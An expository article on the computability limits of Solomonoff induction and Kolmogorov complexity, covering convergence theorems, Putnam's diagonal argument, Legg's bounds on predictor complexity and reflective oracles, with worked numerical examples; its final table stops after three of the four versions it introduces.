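# Computability limits on ideal Bayesian prediction and on certifying the complexity of hypotheses

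## What do ideal Bayesian prediction and hypothesis complexity mean?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts a sequence of observations by averaging over every pattern that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to patterns that have short programs. It uses a probability distribution called the universal prior. A closely related quantity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Bayesian prediction starts from explicit weights on hypotheses and revises them by the rules of probability. Many writers treat the universal prior as the ideal of Bayesian prediction and Kolmogorov complexity as the ideal measure of how simple a hypothesis is. No program can compute either quantity. The practical limits this imposes depend on exactly what a forecaster claims to have computed.

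### A mixture of three hypotheses

Suppose the observations form a sequence of ones and zeros. A hypothesis is a rule that gives every finite sequence a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of the two sequences that extend it by one digit. Such a rule is called a measure. Suppose the hypothesis "all ones" has a starting weight of 1/2, while "fair coin" and "alternating, starting with 1" each have 1/4. The first three observations are 1, 1, 1. Bayes's rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then divides by the total so that the new weights sum to one.

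| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability of 1,1,1 | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 ≈ 0.941 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/17 ≈ 0.059 |
| Alternating | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to 17/32, the probability that the mixture assigned to 1, 1, 1. "All ones" assigns probability 1 to the next observation being a 1, and "fair coin" assigns it 1/2, so the mixture's probability of another 1 is 16/17 + (1/17 × 1/2) = 33/34, or about 0.971. The mixture is now a predictor, a rule that gives a probability for the next observation after any finite sequence.

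A mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so the probability it gives a sequence is at least any one hypothesis's weight times the probability that hypothesis gives the sequence. This property is called dominance, and most of the theory depends on it. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses dominance to show that on any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most −log₂ w bits. This excess is the mixture's regret. It is at most 1 bit against "all ones" and at most 2 bits against either of the other two hypotheses.

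If the ones continue forever, the mixture gives the wrong outcome a probability of 0.125 at the first step, 0.357 at the second, 0.056 at the third and 0.029 at the fourth, and the probability roughly halves at each step after that. These probabilities add up to about 0.60. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give an upper bound on this total for deterministic sequences, the natural logarithm of 1/w, which here is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

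### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

A method meant to handle any pattern needs more than three hypotheses. Solomonoff included every hypothesis that a program can express. There are infinitely many of these, and he weighted them by program length.

A program here is a finite string of bits that a computer reads as instructions. A universal machine is a fixed computer that can imitate any other machine. Its input begins with a description of the other machine, which it then imitates on the rest of the input. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine print x and halt. In the usual version of this definition, no program is the beginning of another, so the numbers 2^(−length), summed over all programs, come to at most one and can serve as weights.

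Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the standard examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, and most of the program specifies the number 10,000. The first n digits of π look random but also have a short program. Most strings have no short program because there are too few short programs. Among strings of a given length, fewer than one in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Similarly, the complexity K(μ) of a hypothesis μ is the length of the shortest program that calculates μ's probabilities to any desired accuracy.

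Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff introduced the quantity as an auxiliary concept while developing a universal prior, and proved the invariance theorem along with it.

That theorem limits how much complexity can depend on the choice of programming language. Let K₁ and K₂ be the complexities under two universal languages. One can write a compiler in the first language that translates programs from the second. The compiler followed by the shortest second-language program for x is a first-language program for x, so K₁(x) is at most K₂(x) plus the length of the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant C, the invariance constant, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

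As strings get longer, the invariance constant becomes negligible relative to their total complexity. For a single string, however, the constant may outweigh everything else, since, as Sterkenburg points out, a suitable change of machine can alter the complexity of a given sequence by any amount. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance confined to contrived machines and propose considering only "natural" machines, for which short compilers exist, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". When comparing two hypotheses, the possible discrepancy doubles because each complexity can shift by up to the constant. If the constant is 1,000 bits, the theorem does not rule out two machines ranking a pair of hypotheses in opposite orders when their complexities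 differ by less than 2,000 bits.

### The universal prior

A toy machine shows how program lengths determine the weights in a Bayesian mixture. It reads its input one bit at a time. If the first bit is 0, it prints ones forever. If the input starts with 10, it copies all later input bits to its output. If the input starts with 11, it prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. When coin flips supply the input, the output begins with 1, 1, 1 if the input starts with 0, which has probability 1/2, or with 10111, which has probability 1/32. The sum, 17/32, is the probability that the three-hypothesis mixture gave to 1, 1, 1. Although the machine is deterministic, "fair coin" is one of its hypotheses, because the program 10 copies random input bits to the output.

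The universal prior is the same construction on a universal machine:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal for x if removing bits from its end would stop it from printing x. Restricting the sum to minimal programs prevents double counting. On the toy machine, for example, 01 prints ones forever, but it is not counted because 0 alone does the same. Each term 2^(−length(p)) is the probability that random bits begin with p, so M(x) is the probability that the machine, fed random bits, produces output beginning with x. Short programs contribute most because each extra bit halves the contribution.

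Rathmanner and Hutter describe a second way to arrive at M, up to a constant factor. It gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)) and forms the Bayesian mixture, as with the three hypotheses above.

Unlike the small mixture, M can lose probability as the output gets longer. Suppose the toy machine, on input 11, prints 1, 0 and then computes forever without printing anything more. The probability that the output begins 1, 0 is then 5/16, of which 1/4 comes from this program. The continuations 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1 together have probability only 1/16, because the program never prints a third bit and its 1/4 is lost. Every universal machine has programs that stop printing in this way, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). A function that allows such losses is called a semimeasure.

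One can read the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg is not persuaded and treats semimeasures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a class of hypotheses that contains its own universal mixture. Solomonoff removed the missing probability by rescaling the probabilities of each sequence's two continuations so that they sum to the probability of the sequence, without changing their ratio. This normalised version is less computable, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that it is a true measure and keeps the dominance property.

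### Dominance and the convergence theorem

Let μ be any computable measure, meaning a hypothesis whose probabilities some program can calculate. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the dominance of the universal prior as

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x), for every finite sequence x.

Strictly this holds for the mixture with weights 2^(−K), and M itself brings in a further constant factor that depends on the machine. Solomonoff's convergence theorem follows from it. Suppose μ generates the data. Write M(0|x) = M(x0)/M(x) for the probability that the universal prior gives to a 0 after x, and μ(0|x) for the true probability. Let Sₙ be the expected value of (M(0|x) − μ(0|x))² at the nth prediction, averaged over the pasts x that μ might have produced. Then

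S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2)/2.

The proof starts from dominance, which limits the universal prior's regret against μ to at most K(μ) bits on every sequence. The average regret over data from μ is the sum of one non-negative term per prediction, the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities. These terms therefore add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2 in natural units, where the factor ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts bits into natural logarithms. A standard inequality then limits each squared error to half the corresponding relative entropy. The machine-dependent factor in the dominance of M adds a constant to the final bound.

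For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, and leaving that constant aside, the expected squared errors over an unlimited future sum to at most about 34.7. At most 3,466 predictions can therefore have an expected squared error of 0.01 or more, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in the probability. The theorem does not determine when these predictions occur. Vitányi and Li add that Sₙ must fall to zero faster than 1/n, but a finite sum does not guarantee this, since larger errors can recur at ever longer intervals.

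*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a bound for a source μ that generates one definite sequence. If we subtract from 1 the probability that M gives to the correct next symbol at each step, the differences sum to at most K(μ) × ln 2. This is the bound of 0.69 from the three-hypothesis example, with the weight 1/2 replaced by 2^(−K(μ)).

Solomonoff's paper on convergence theorems dates from July 1978, fourteen years after his original proposal, according to the bibliography in Royal Holloway's *Ray Solomonoff*. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the theorem the key result justifying the method. An ordinary Bayesian has to hope that a hand-picked list includes the true source, but M's total error is finite for every computable source and grows only in proportion to the source's complexity. Later work also compared numbers of mistakes. Leike and Hutter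 report that if a predictor given μ makes E errors on average, Solomonoff's makes E plus a term of order √E. By 1997 Solomonoff was calling his algorithmic probability "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems.

Whether this predictor deserves to be called ideal is open to dispute even before considering computability. The theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data, and Sterkenburg insists that this is an assumption about the world like any other. He also doubts that the preference for simplicity matters much, because convergence follows from dominance, and a mixture over all computable measures has dominance with any positive weights. That seems right for eventual convergence, but the weights still determine the size of the bound for each source, and therefore which sources the predictor learns quickly. The weights in turn depend on the choice of universal machine.

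### Levels of computability

Uncomputable quantities differ widely in how closely a program can approximate them. The standard reference point is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No program solves it in every case. If a program H did, we could then build a program D that takes the text of any program q and uses H to find out whether q halts on its own text. D loops forever if q halts and halts if q loops. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

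Running a program can confirm that it halts, but not that it runs forever. Because of this asymmetry, there are levels between computable and hopeless. In the table, p and q are programs.

| Level | What some program delivers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value to any requested accuracy, after which it halts | Whether p halts within 1,000 steps: run p for 1,000 steps |
| Lower semicomputable | Estimates that only rise towards the value | 1 if p ever halts, otherwise 0: report 0, and switch to 1 if p halts |
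| Upper semicomputable | Estimates that only fall towards the value | 0 if p ever halts, otherwise 1: report 1, and switch to 0 if p halts |
| Limit-computable | Estimates that converge to the value but may move either way meanwhile | 1 if p halts and q never does: report 1 while p has halted and q is still running, and 0 at all other times |

Everything on the first level also belongs to the other three, and both semicomputable levels lie inside the limit-computable one. Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable quantity as one with an "anytime algorithm", which the user can stop at any moment to read off a provisional answer. The answer will be close to the true value if the program has run long enough, but the user cannot tell whether it has. Neth (2022) stresses in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that successive answers also need not get closer to the true value at each step.

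Kolmogorov complexity is upper semicomputable. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted so far. The recorded length can only decrease, but it may not be final, because a shorter program that is still running could later print x and halt. M(x) is lower semicomputable by a similar procedure, which adds 2^(−length(p)) to a running total each time a new minimal program p has printed x.

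Prediction uses the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which is harder to approximate than M itself. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise at unknown rates, so their ratio can go up or down. Leike and Hutter prove that these conditional probabilities are limit-computable but neither lower nor upper semicomputable.

For a true measure, rising estimates would be enough to compute the value. Once the estimates for the two continuations of a sequence of known probability add up to within 0.01 of that probability, each must be within 0.01 of its true value, and the program can stop. Because M leaks probability, the total for the two continuations is unknown, so the program can't tell when to stop. Solomonoff's normalised version restores the total but is only limit-computable. Discarding every program that eventually stops producing output makes matters worse, because recognising those programs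 is harder than the halting problem. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the resulting function is not even limit-computable.

### Four separate claims

The makers of a forecasting system might make any of four claims about it. The first is that it predicts as well as the ideal, meaning that its total loss stays within a fixed amount of the ideal predictor's. The second is that its posterior is correct, meaning that its weights on hypotheses are the ones Bayes's rule yields from a stated prior. The third is that its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when it reports 0.7, the event happens about 70 per cent of the time. The fourth is that it can report the complexity of a hypothesis. People easily confuse these claims, but small examples show that none of them implies all the others.

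The three-hypothesis mixture, which stands in here for ideal prediction, is itself a computable measure, so it can also be treated as a single hypothesis. A system that puts all its weight on this hypothesis will always make the same predictions as the original mixture, but it never uses the length of any program. After 1, 1, 1, it gives "all ones" a weight of zero, while the original gives it 0.941. Solomonoff's theorem likewise shows that the predicted probabilities come close to the true ones, but it does not identify the true hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter regard that identification as unnecessary for good prediction. The most probable hypothesis is not a substitute for the mixture either. In an example from Vitányi and Li, a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence favours 1/3 by two to one. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, while the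 best prediction is 4/9.

A posterior can be correct given the prior and still produce bad predictions if the hypotheses don't include the true source. Suppose the three-hypothesis mixture is used to predict flips of a coin that gives a 1 nine times in ten. The sequence eventually rules out "all ones" and "alternating", so Bayes's rule puts all the weight on "fair coin". From then on, the mixture gives a 1 a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Its loss is 1 bit per observation, while a predictor that knew the coin's bias would average 0.47 bits.

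Calibration is weak in a different way. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., a forecaster who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, since half of the observations are ones. This forecaster's total loss grows by 1 bit per observation, while the three-hypothesis mixture loses less than 2 bits over the infinite sequence, because "alternating" started with a weight of 1/4. The forecaster also needs no posterior and no measure of complexity.

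Suppose a system is given the exact complexity K of each of the three hypotheses. These values depend on the hypotheses and the universal machine, not on the data, so the system could have them all correct and still ignore the data, reporting 0.9 for every toss of a fair coin. The values also mean little until the system's makers name the machine. Grünwald and Vitányi similarly call a bare statement that some string has complexity b "not very meaningful", because the definition fixes K only up to an additive constant.

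## Why can no program predict every computable pattern?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted an inductive logic, a set of formal rules that would fix how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such rules could do what he took Carnap to be after. According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam understood the goal as a "universal learning machine". His argument rests on two conditions, which Sterkenburg's later chapter puts in a simple form:

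1. The predictor converges on every computable sequence. Whenever some program prints the observations, the probability that the predictor gives to the correct next observation tends to 1.
2. The predictor is itself computable.

No predictor can both learn every pattern that a program can produce and follow a rule that someone can carry out. Both conditions seem reasonable, since a person who studied the data for long enough might spot any such pattern, and a rule that nobody can carry out is hardly a method.

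Given any computable predictor, we can write a second program that runs it on the empty sequence and prints whichever bit received the lower probability. The second program then runs the predictor on the bits printed so far, prints the less probable next bit, and repeats this step forever. The two probabilities sum to one, so the lower is never above 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable because a program prints it, but the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first condition.

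This proof has a small gap, because no estimate of a probability, however accurate, can confirm that it is exactly 1/2. The second program doesn't need to confirm this. If it uses estimates accurate to within 0.01, every bit it prints has a probability of at most 0.51, which still rules out convergence.

### Laplace's rule against its own adversary

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the next observation is a 1 with probability (ones + 1)/(trials + 2). The table shows six steps of the adversarial program, with ties going to 0.

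| Step | Ones so far / trials so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit printed | Probability of that bit | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 / 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1 / 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 / 3 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2 / 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 / 5 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 | 1.22 |

The adversary prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, a very simple pattern. The rule loses 1 bit at each odd step and slightly more than 1 bit at each even step. After 100 observations it has lost about 103 bits, compared with 100 for a forecaster that always assigns probability 1/2 and 0 for one that predicts the alternation with certainty.

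Adding the alternating sequence as a hypothesis doesn't solve the problem, because each repair produces a new program with an adversarial sequence of its own. Suppose a mixture gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to "0, 1, 0, 1, ...". It gives an opening 0 a probability of 3/4, so the new adversary prints a 1. That eliminates the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, and the sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

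### Universal over patterns, or over methods

Sterkenburg distinguishes two meanings of "universal". A predictor is universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the true ones whichever computable measure generates the data. It is universally optimal if it does about as well as every computable predictor on any sequence.

For reliability in this sense to cover everything that could happen, nature must be computable, which is a claim about physics that is hard to assess. Optimality requires only that our forecasting methods be computable, which is far easier to accept because people can write any method they can use as a program. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Optimality also resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach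 accepted that nobody could guarantee that induction would succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds wherever success is possible.

Dropping Putnam's second condition makes both kinds of universality possible. There are countably many programs, so one can give every computable measure a positive weight and form the Bayesian mixture. Dominance makes the mixture reliable for every computable measure and limits its regret even on sequences that no program could print. The mixture may predict badly on such a sequence, but no computable predictor's total loss is lower by more than a fixed amount. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture can still fail to converge on a sequence where some computable predictor converges.

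For any computable predictor, the diagonal argument constructs a computable sequence on which the predictor loses at least about 1 bit per observation. Another program that computes the sequence and predicts it with certainty loses nothing, so the predictor's regret grows without limit. Assuming that nature is computable doesn't avoid this problem, because the adversarial sequence is itself computable, and neither does allowing nature to be uncomputable, because the failure of optimality depends only on comparing the two programs.

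The mixture is exempt from this limit only because it is not a program. Computing it would require a list of the programs that always answer. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives a short proof that no program can print such a list. If one did, another program could take any number k, run the kth program on the list with k as its input, and add one to the result. This new program would always answer, yet it would differ from every program on the list. Solomonoff's approach also admits semimeasures, which a program can list, but Sterkenburg argues that a further diagonal argument applies to that larger class.

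### The universal prior is uncomputable

The adversarial construction also proves that no program computes the universal prior M. Leike and Hutter suppose that some program does. M(x) is positive for every finite sequence x, so a program could also compute the conditional probabilities M(0|x) and M(1|x). It could then print a sequence z in which each bit is 0 if M gives a 1 more than 1/2 at that point, and is 1 otherwise. M is a semimeasure, so its two conditional probabilities sum to at most 1, and each bit of z has a conditional probability of at most 1/2. Multiplying these together gives

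M(first t bits of z) ≤ 2^(−t).

But z now has a program. Call its length L. That program alone contributes 2^(−L) to M, so

M(first t bits of z) ≥ 2^(−L), for every t.

This follows from applying dominance to the hypothesis that z is certain. The two inequalities contradict each other once t exceeds L, so M is not computable.

Leike and Hutter assume that the program can decide whether M exceeds a given fraction, but a weaker assumption is enough, namely that it can estimate M to any accuracy. If the estimated conditional probabilities are accurate to within 0.1, each bit of z has a conditional probability of at most 0.6, so M of the first t bits is at most 0.6^t. If L were 1,000, the exact version would reach a contradiction at step 1,001 and the version with estimates at step 1,357. The same argument applies to Solomonoff's normalised prior, which also has dominance.

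Like any other predictor, the ideal predictor M has an adversarial sequence. This sequence, z, exists mathematically, and M loses at least 1 bit per step on it. But no program prints z, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not cover it and still holds.

### What greater power costs

A program might be designed to learn only the simple computable sequences. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) works out how complex such a program has to be. Legg's predictors output a bit instead of a probability, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. He puts no limit on running time, memory or the amount of data.

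A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always outputs 0 will learn any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, no matter how long and patternless its beginning is. This leaves open whether some short program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

For any computable predictor, an adversary program that is hardly longer can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to predict. The adversary consists of the predictor's own program and a short routine that flips each output. A predictor of complexity k therefore gets every bit wrong on some sequence of complexity at most k + c, where the constant c does not depend on the predictor. If the predictor guesses randomly, the adversary estimates the probability of each guess and outputs the less likely bit, which keeps the predictor's success rate at about a half or below.

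Suppose a predictor of complexity k learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n but at most k + c, so k is greater than n − c. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits must itself have a complexity of more than 1,000 − c bits.

Legg also constructs a predictor that comes close to this bound. Let h be the number of programs with at most n bits that print symbols forever. The predictor has h built in. After k observations, it runs all the programs with at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then finds one whose first k symbols match the data and outputs that program's next symbol. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever reach k + 1 symbols, and the first k symbols are enough to tell their different outputs apart. From then on, the predictor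 makes no mistakes on any sequence of complexity up to n. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), specifying it takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the program.

The predictor needs exactly the right h. Suppose there are only three programs. The first prints ones forever, the second prints 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the third prints 1, 0, 1 and then keeps running without printing anything more. The correct h is 2. If h were set to 3, the predictor would stall after three observations, waiting for a fourth symbol that the third program never prints. If h were set to 1, it could stop waiting as soon as the first program had printed enough, and on alternating data it might then have no matching program to copy.

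No program computes h from n. If one did, the predictor could calculate h and would need to store only n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. For large n, that would violate the lower bound. A suitable predictor exists for each n, since one of the 2^(n+1) candidate numbers must be right, but no general method can determine which one.

### What mathematics cannot prove about strong predictors

Legg's last theorem concerns statements of the form "program p learns every sequence of complexity at most n". Suppose a formal system of mathematics has proofs that a program can check, and every statement of this form that it proves is true. Then there is a threshold m such that the system cannot prove any of these statements with n above m, whatever the program p, even though infinitely many of them are true.

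The proof uses a program that, given n, searches all the proofs in the system until it finds one whose conclusion is "p learns every sequence of complexity at most n" for some p, and then outputs p. The program consists of a fixed part and a description of n, so its length is a constant plus a multiple of log n. If the search succeeds, the complexity of p is at most this length plus a constant. But any predictor that learns all these sequences has a complexity of at least n − c, which exceeds that bound when n is large, so for large n the search never succeeds. Legg modelled the argument on Gregory Chaitin's theorem about proofs that a string has high complexity.

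Legg states the theorem for any "consistent" system, but his proof needs a stronger assumption. It infers that p has this power from the fact that the system proves it, and a consistent system can still prove false statements. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, but gives no calculation.

Ordinary mathematics is enough to prove that a suitable predictor exists for every n, as Legg's construction shows. It is also enough to prove that his predictor works if its built-in number equals h. Beyond the threshold, however, no proof can establish that a particular program has this power. Legg infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That seems too strong as a conclusion about prediction as a whole, because the theorem concerns one very demanding guarantee, and proofs about narrower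 classes of sequences are still possible.

### Are adversarial sequences contrived?

One could object that natural processes don't run a forecaster's program and then do the opposite of what it predicts. One of Legg's results partly supports this objection. He proves that some sequences cannot be learned by any predictor shorter than n bits, but that all such sequences are extremely slow to compute when n is large. If a program prints the kth symbol of a sequence within 2^k steps for all large k, then one short, fixed predictor learns the sequence. After k observations, this predictor runs every program of up to k bits for 2^(k+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program that agrees with the data. Sequences that defeat all short predictors therefore take too long to generate in practice.

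This is of little help to practical forecasters. After 100 observations, Legg's short predictor already needs about 6 × 10^60 steps to make its next prediction. Any predictor fast enough to use in practice has an adversarial sequence that can be generated in about the same time, by running the predictor and flipping each output.

Belot uses a game to measure how many sequences a program predicts badly. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a block of bits of any finite length. For any program that always outputs a prediction, the second player has a computable strategy that prevents the program's long-run error rate from being below one half, whatever the first player does. If the program's first 100 predictions were right, for example, the second player adds 201 bits, each the opposite of the program's prediction, and the success rate falls below a third. On every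 later turn, the second player again adds enough bits to bring the rate below a third. In a topological sense, then, the sequences on which the program beats chance are exceptional among all computable sequences. This result does not determine how often hard-to-predict sequences occur in the world.

Belot traces the exact boundary of this impossibility to work by Karlis Podnieks in the 1970s. No program learns every computable sequence with only finitely many mistakes, even if it may sometimes fail to answer. But a predictor that may fail to answer can achieve an error rate that tends to zero on every computable sequence. After n observations, it searches the first log₂ n programs in a fixed list for one that reproduces the data and supplies a further bit, then outputs that bit. A listed program that has led to a mistake no longer fits the data, so it never leads to another. On a sequence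 printed by the tenth program in the list, there are at most about 1,044 wrong or missing predictions in the first million. On some other inputs, the search runs forever. Putnam's construction fails against this predictor because an adversary that runs it eventually gets stuck waiting for a prediction and never prints an infinite sequence.

Belot shows that a computable Bayesian prior can imitate this program. The prior gives the bit that the program outputs a probability just above 1/2, and closer to 1/2 the longer the program takes to answer. If the program never answers, each bit gets exactly 1/2. On every computable sequence, the bit to which this prior gives the higher probability is wrong only a vanishing fraction of the time. But its probabilities never exceed 0.51, so its log loss is at least 0.97 bits per observation, barely better than the 1 bit from always predicting 1/2. Belot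 also proves that a computable prior can become confident, with probabilities that tend to 1, only on classes of sequences learnable by some program that always answers. Putnam's limit therefore still applies to anyone who needs usable probabilities.

### Environments that contain the predictor

Some environments contain the forecaster's program. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player can run the first player's program, the second player's best moves form the kind of sequence Putnam described.

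The difficulty grows when both players try this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an infinite regress, in which player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1. Game theorists have studied a version of the question since Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's work in 1993. They look for a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. This is called the grain of truth problem because each player must give some positive probability, a grain of truth, to what the others actually do.

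*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates how easily a class of strategies can fail to contain the best responses to uncertainty about its members. In its example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the class consists of strategies that cooperate until a set time, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best responses to uncertainty about these strategies also belong to the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, puts the best responses outside the class. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no rich class would contain its own best responses.

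Leike and his co-authors use a reflective oracle to avoid the problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query. Here, each query consists of a program, an input and a fraction p, and the question is whether the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability greater than p. The program may use random bits and the oracle itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise, including when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, it may answer at random.

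A contrarian program queries the oracle about whether it is itself more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more often than not, and the oracle's definition would require a to equal 1. If a were above 1/2, the program would output 0 more often than not, and the definition would require a to equal 0. Only a = 1/2 is consistent, so the program behaves like a fair coin and a forecast of 1/2 is correct. That forecast still has a loss of 1 bit per observation, but no other predictor does better on average against a fair coin.

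The random answers are essential. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a fellowship project, explains why an ordinary oracle with fixed answers does not solve the problem. Suppose that every program can use a device that solves the halting problem. Programs can then compute the universal predictor for the old class of hypotheses. But the programs that use the device define a larger class, and none of them can compute the universal predictor for that class.

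With a reflective oracle, the universal predictor belongs to the class that it dominates. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for strategies in games, and Kusum uses the same construction for sequences. Without the oracle, the obstacle is the denominator of the universal prior's conditional probabilities. The new construction uses a program that can read its own code. The program queries the oracle about itself, finds its own probability for the past data by trying one threshold after another, and uses that probability as the denominator. The resulting predictor's regret against any hypothesis in the class is at most the complexity of that hypothesis in bits. This guarantee covers environments that run the predictor, which Putnam's argument shows is impossible for an ordinary program.

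Kusum also considers patterns that cover only part of the data. Suppose that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Kusum cites earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showing that the ordinary universal prior can fail to learn even this pattern, although the normalised version succeeds. The predictor built on a reflective oracle also succeeds.

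The regress in games has a definite outcome when the players share a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated computable game almost surely come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that universal predictors exist for universes containing agents that use those same predictors, again with the help of a special oracle.

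None of this yields a program that could serve as the predictor. Leike and colleagues show by another diagonal argument that no reflective oracle is computable. If a program could compute the oracle's probability of answering yes, the contrarian program could calculate that probability instead of querying the oracle, and do the opposite with certainty. Its output would be predictable, so the oracle would have to answer correctly, but the contrarian program would make that answer wrong.

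Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and the proof gives an algorithm that works through finite tables of answers. A table at stage k covers the first k queries in a fixed list, to a precision of 2^(−k), and a program can check in finite time whether the table is consistent so far. The algorithm extends consistent tables and abandons those whose extensions all turn out to be inconsistent. Its answers converge, which puts these oracles at the same level of computability as the universal prior's conditional probabilities. Reflective oracles widen the range of environments the ideal predictor can handle, but they do not make the predictor more computable.

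The guarantee also requires that the environment have access to nothing more powerful than the shared oracle. An environment that could solve the halting problem could calculate a limit-computable oracle's answer probabilities and always print the less likely bit. Any real player must also stop the approximation at a fixed stage, which makes the player an ordinary program, so some computable sequence defeats it.

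## Can a system approximate the ideal and say how far off it is?

No program computes the universal prior M, but a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to it. A forecaster has to stop at some point and use the latest estimate. The usefulness of that estimate depends on how far it could still be from the true value.

### Running every program at once

At stage t, the algorithm runs the universal machine for t steps on every input of up to t bits. Whenever the machine finishes printing the data x after reading exactly the bits of some program p, the algorithm adds 2^(−length(p)) to a running total. It counts each p once and ignores longer inputs that begin with p, because the machine prints x before reading their extra bits. A program that runs forever doesn't delay the others, because it gets only t steps in stage t. Leike and Hutter use this procedure to show that M is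 lower semicomputable.

On the three-rule toy machine from the first section, with data 1, 1, 1, the total reaches 1/2 once the input 0 has printed three ones, and 17/32 once the input 10111 has done the same. We can tell from the three rules that the total will rise no further, but no general method can determine this for a universal machine. The work also grows quickly, since stage 40 alone involves about 2.2 trillion inputs.

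To predict the next observation, the algorithm keeps two totals, one for x followed by a 1 and one for x followed by a 0. It estimates the probability of a 1 by dividing the first total by the sum of both.

### Four versions of the prior

Leike and Hutter place four versions of the universal prior on a scale of computability. The first two are M and Solomonoff's normalised M. The third leaves out every program that eventually stops producing output, and the fourth rescales the third so that its probabilities sum to one. The scale extends beyond limit-computability by allowing programs to consult an oracle that solves the halting problem.

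| Version | Probability of a finite sequence | Probability of the next observation |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| M, normalised | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Trimmed mixture | Upper semicomputable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
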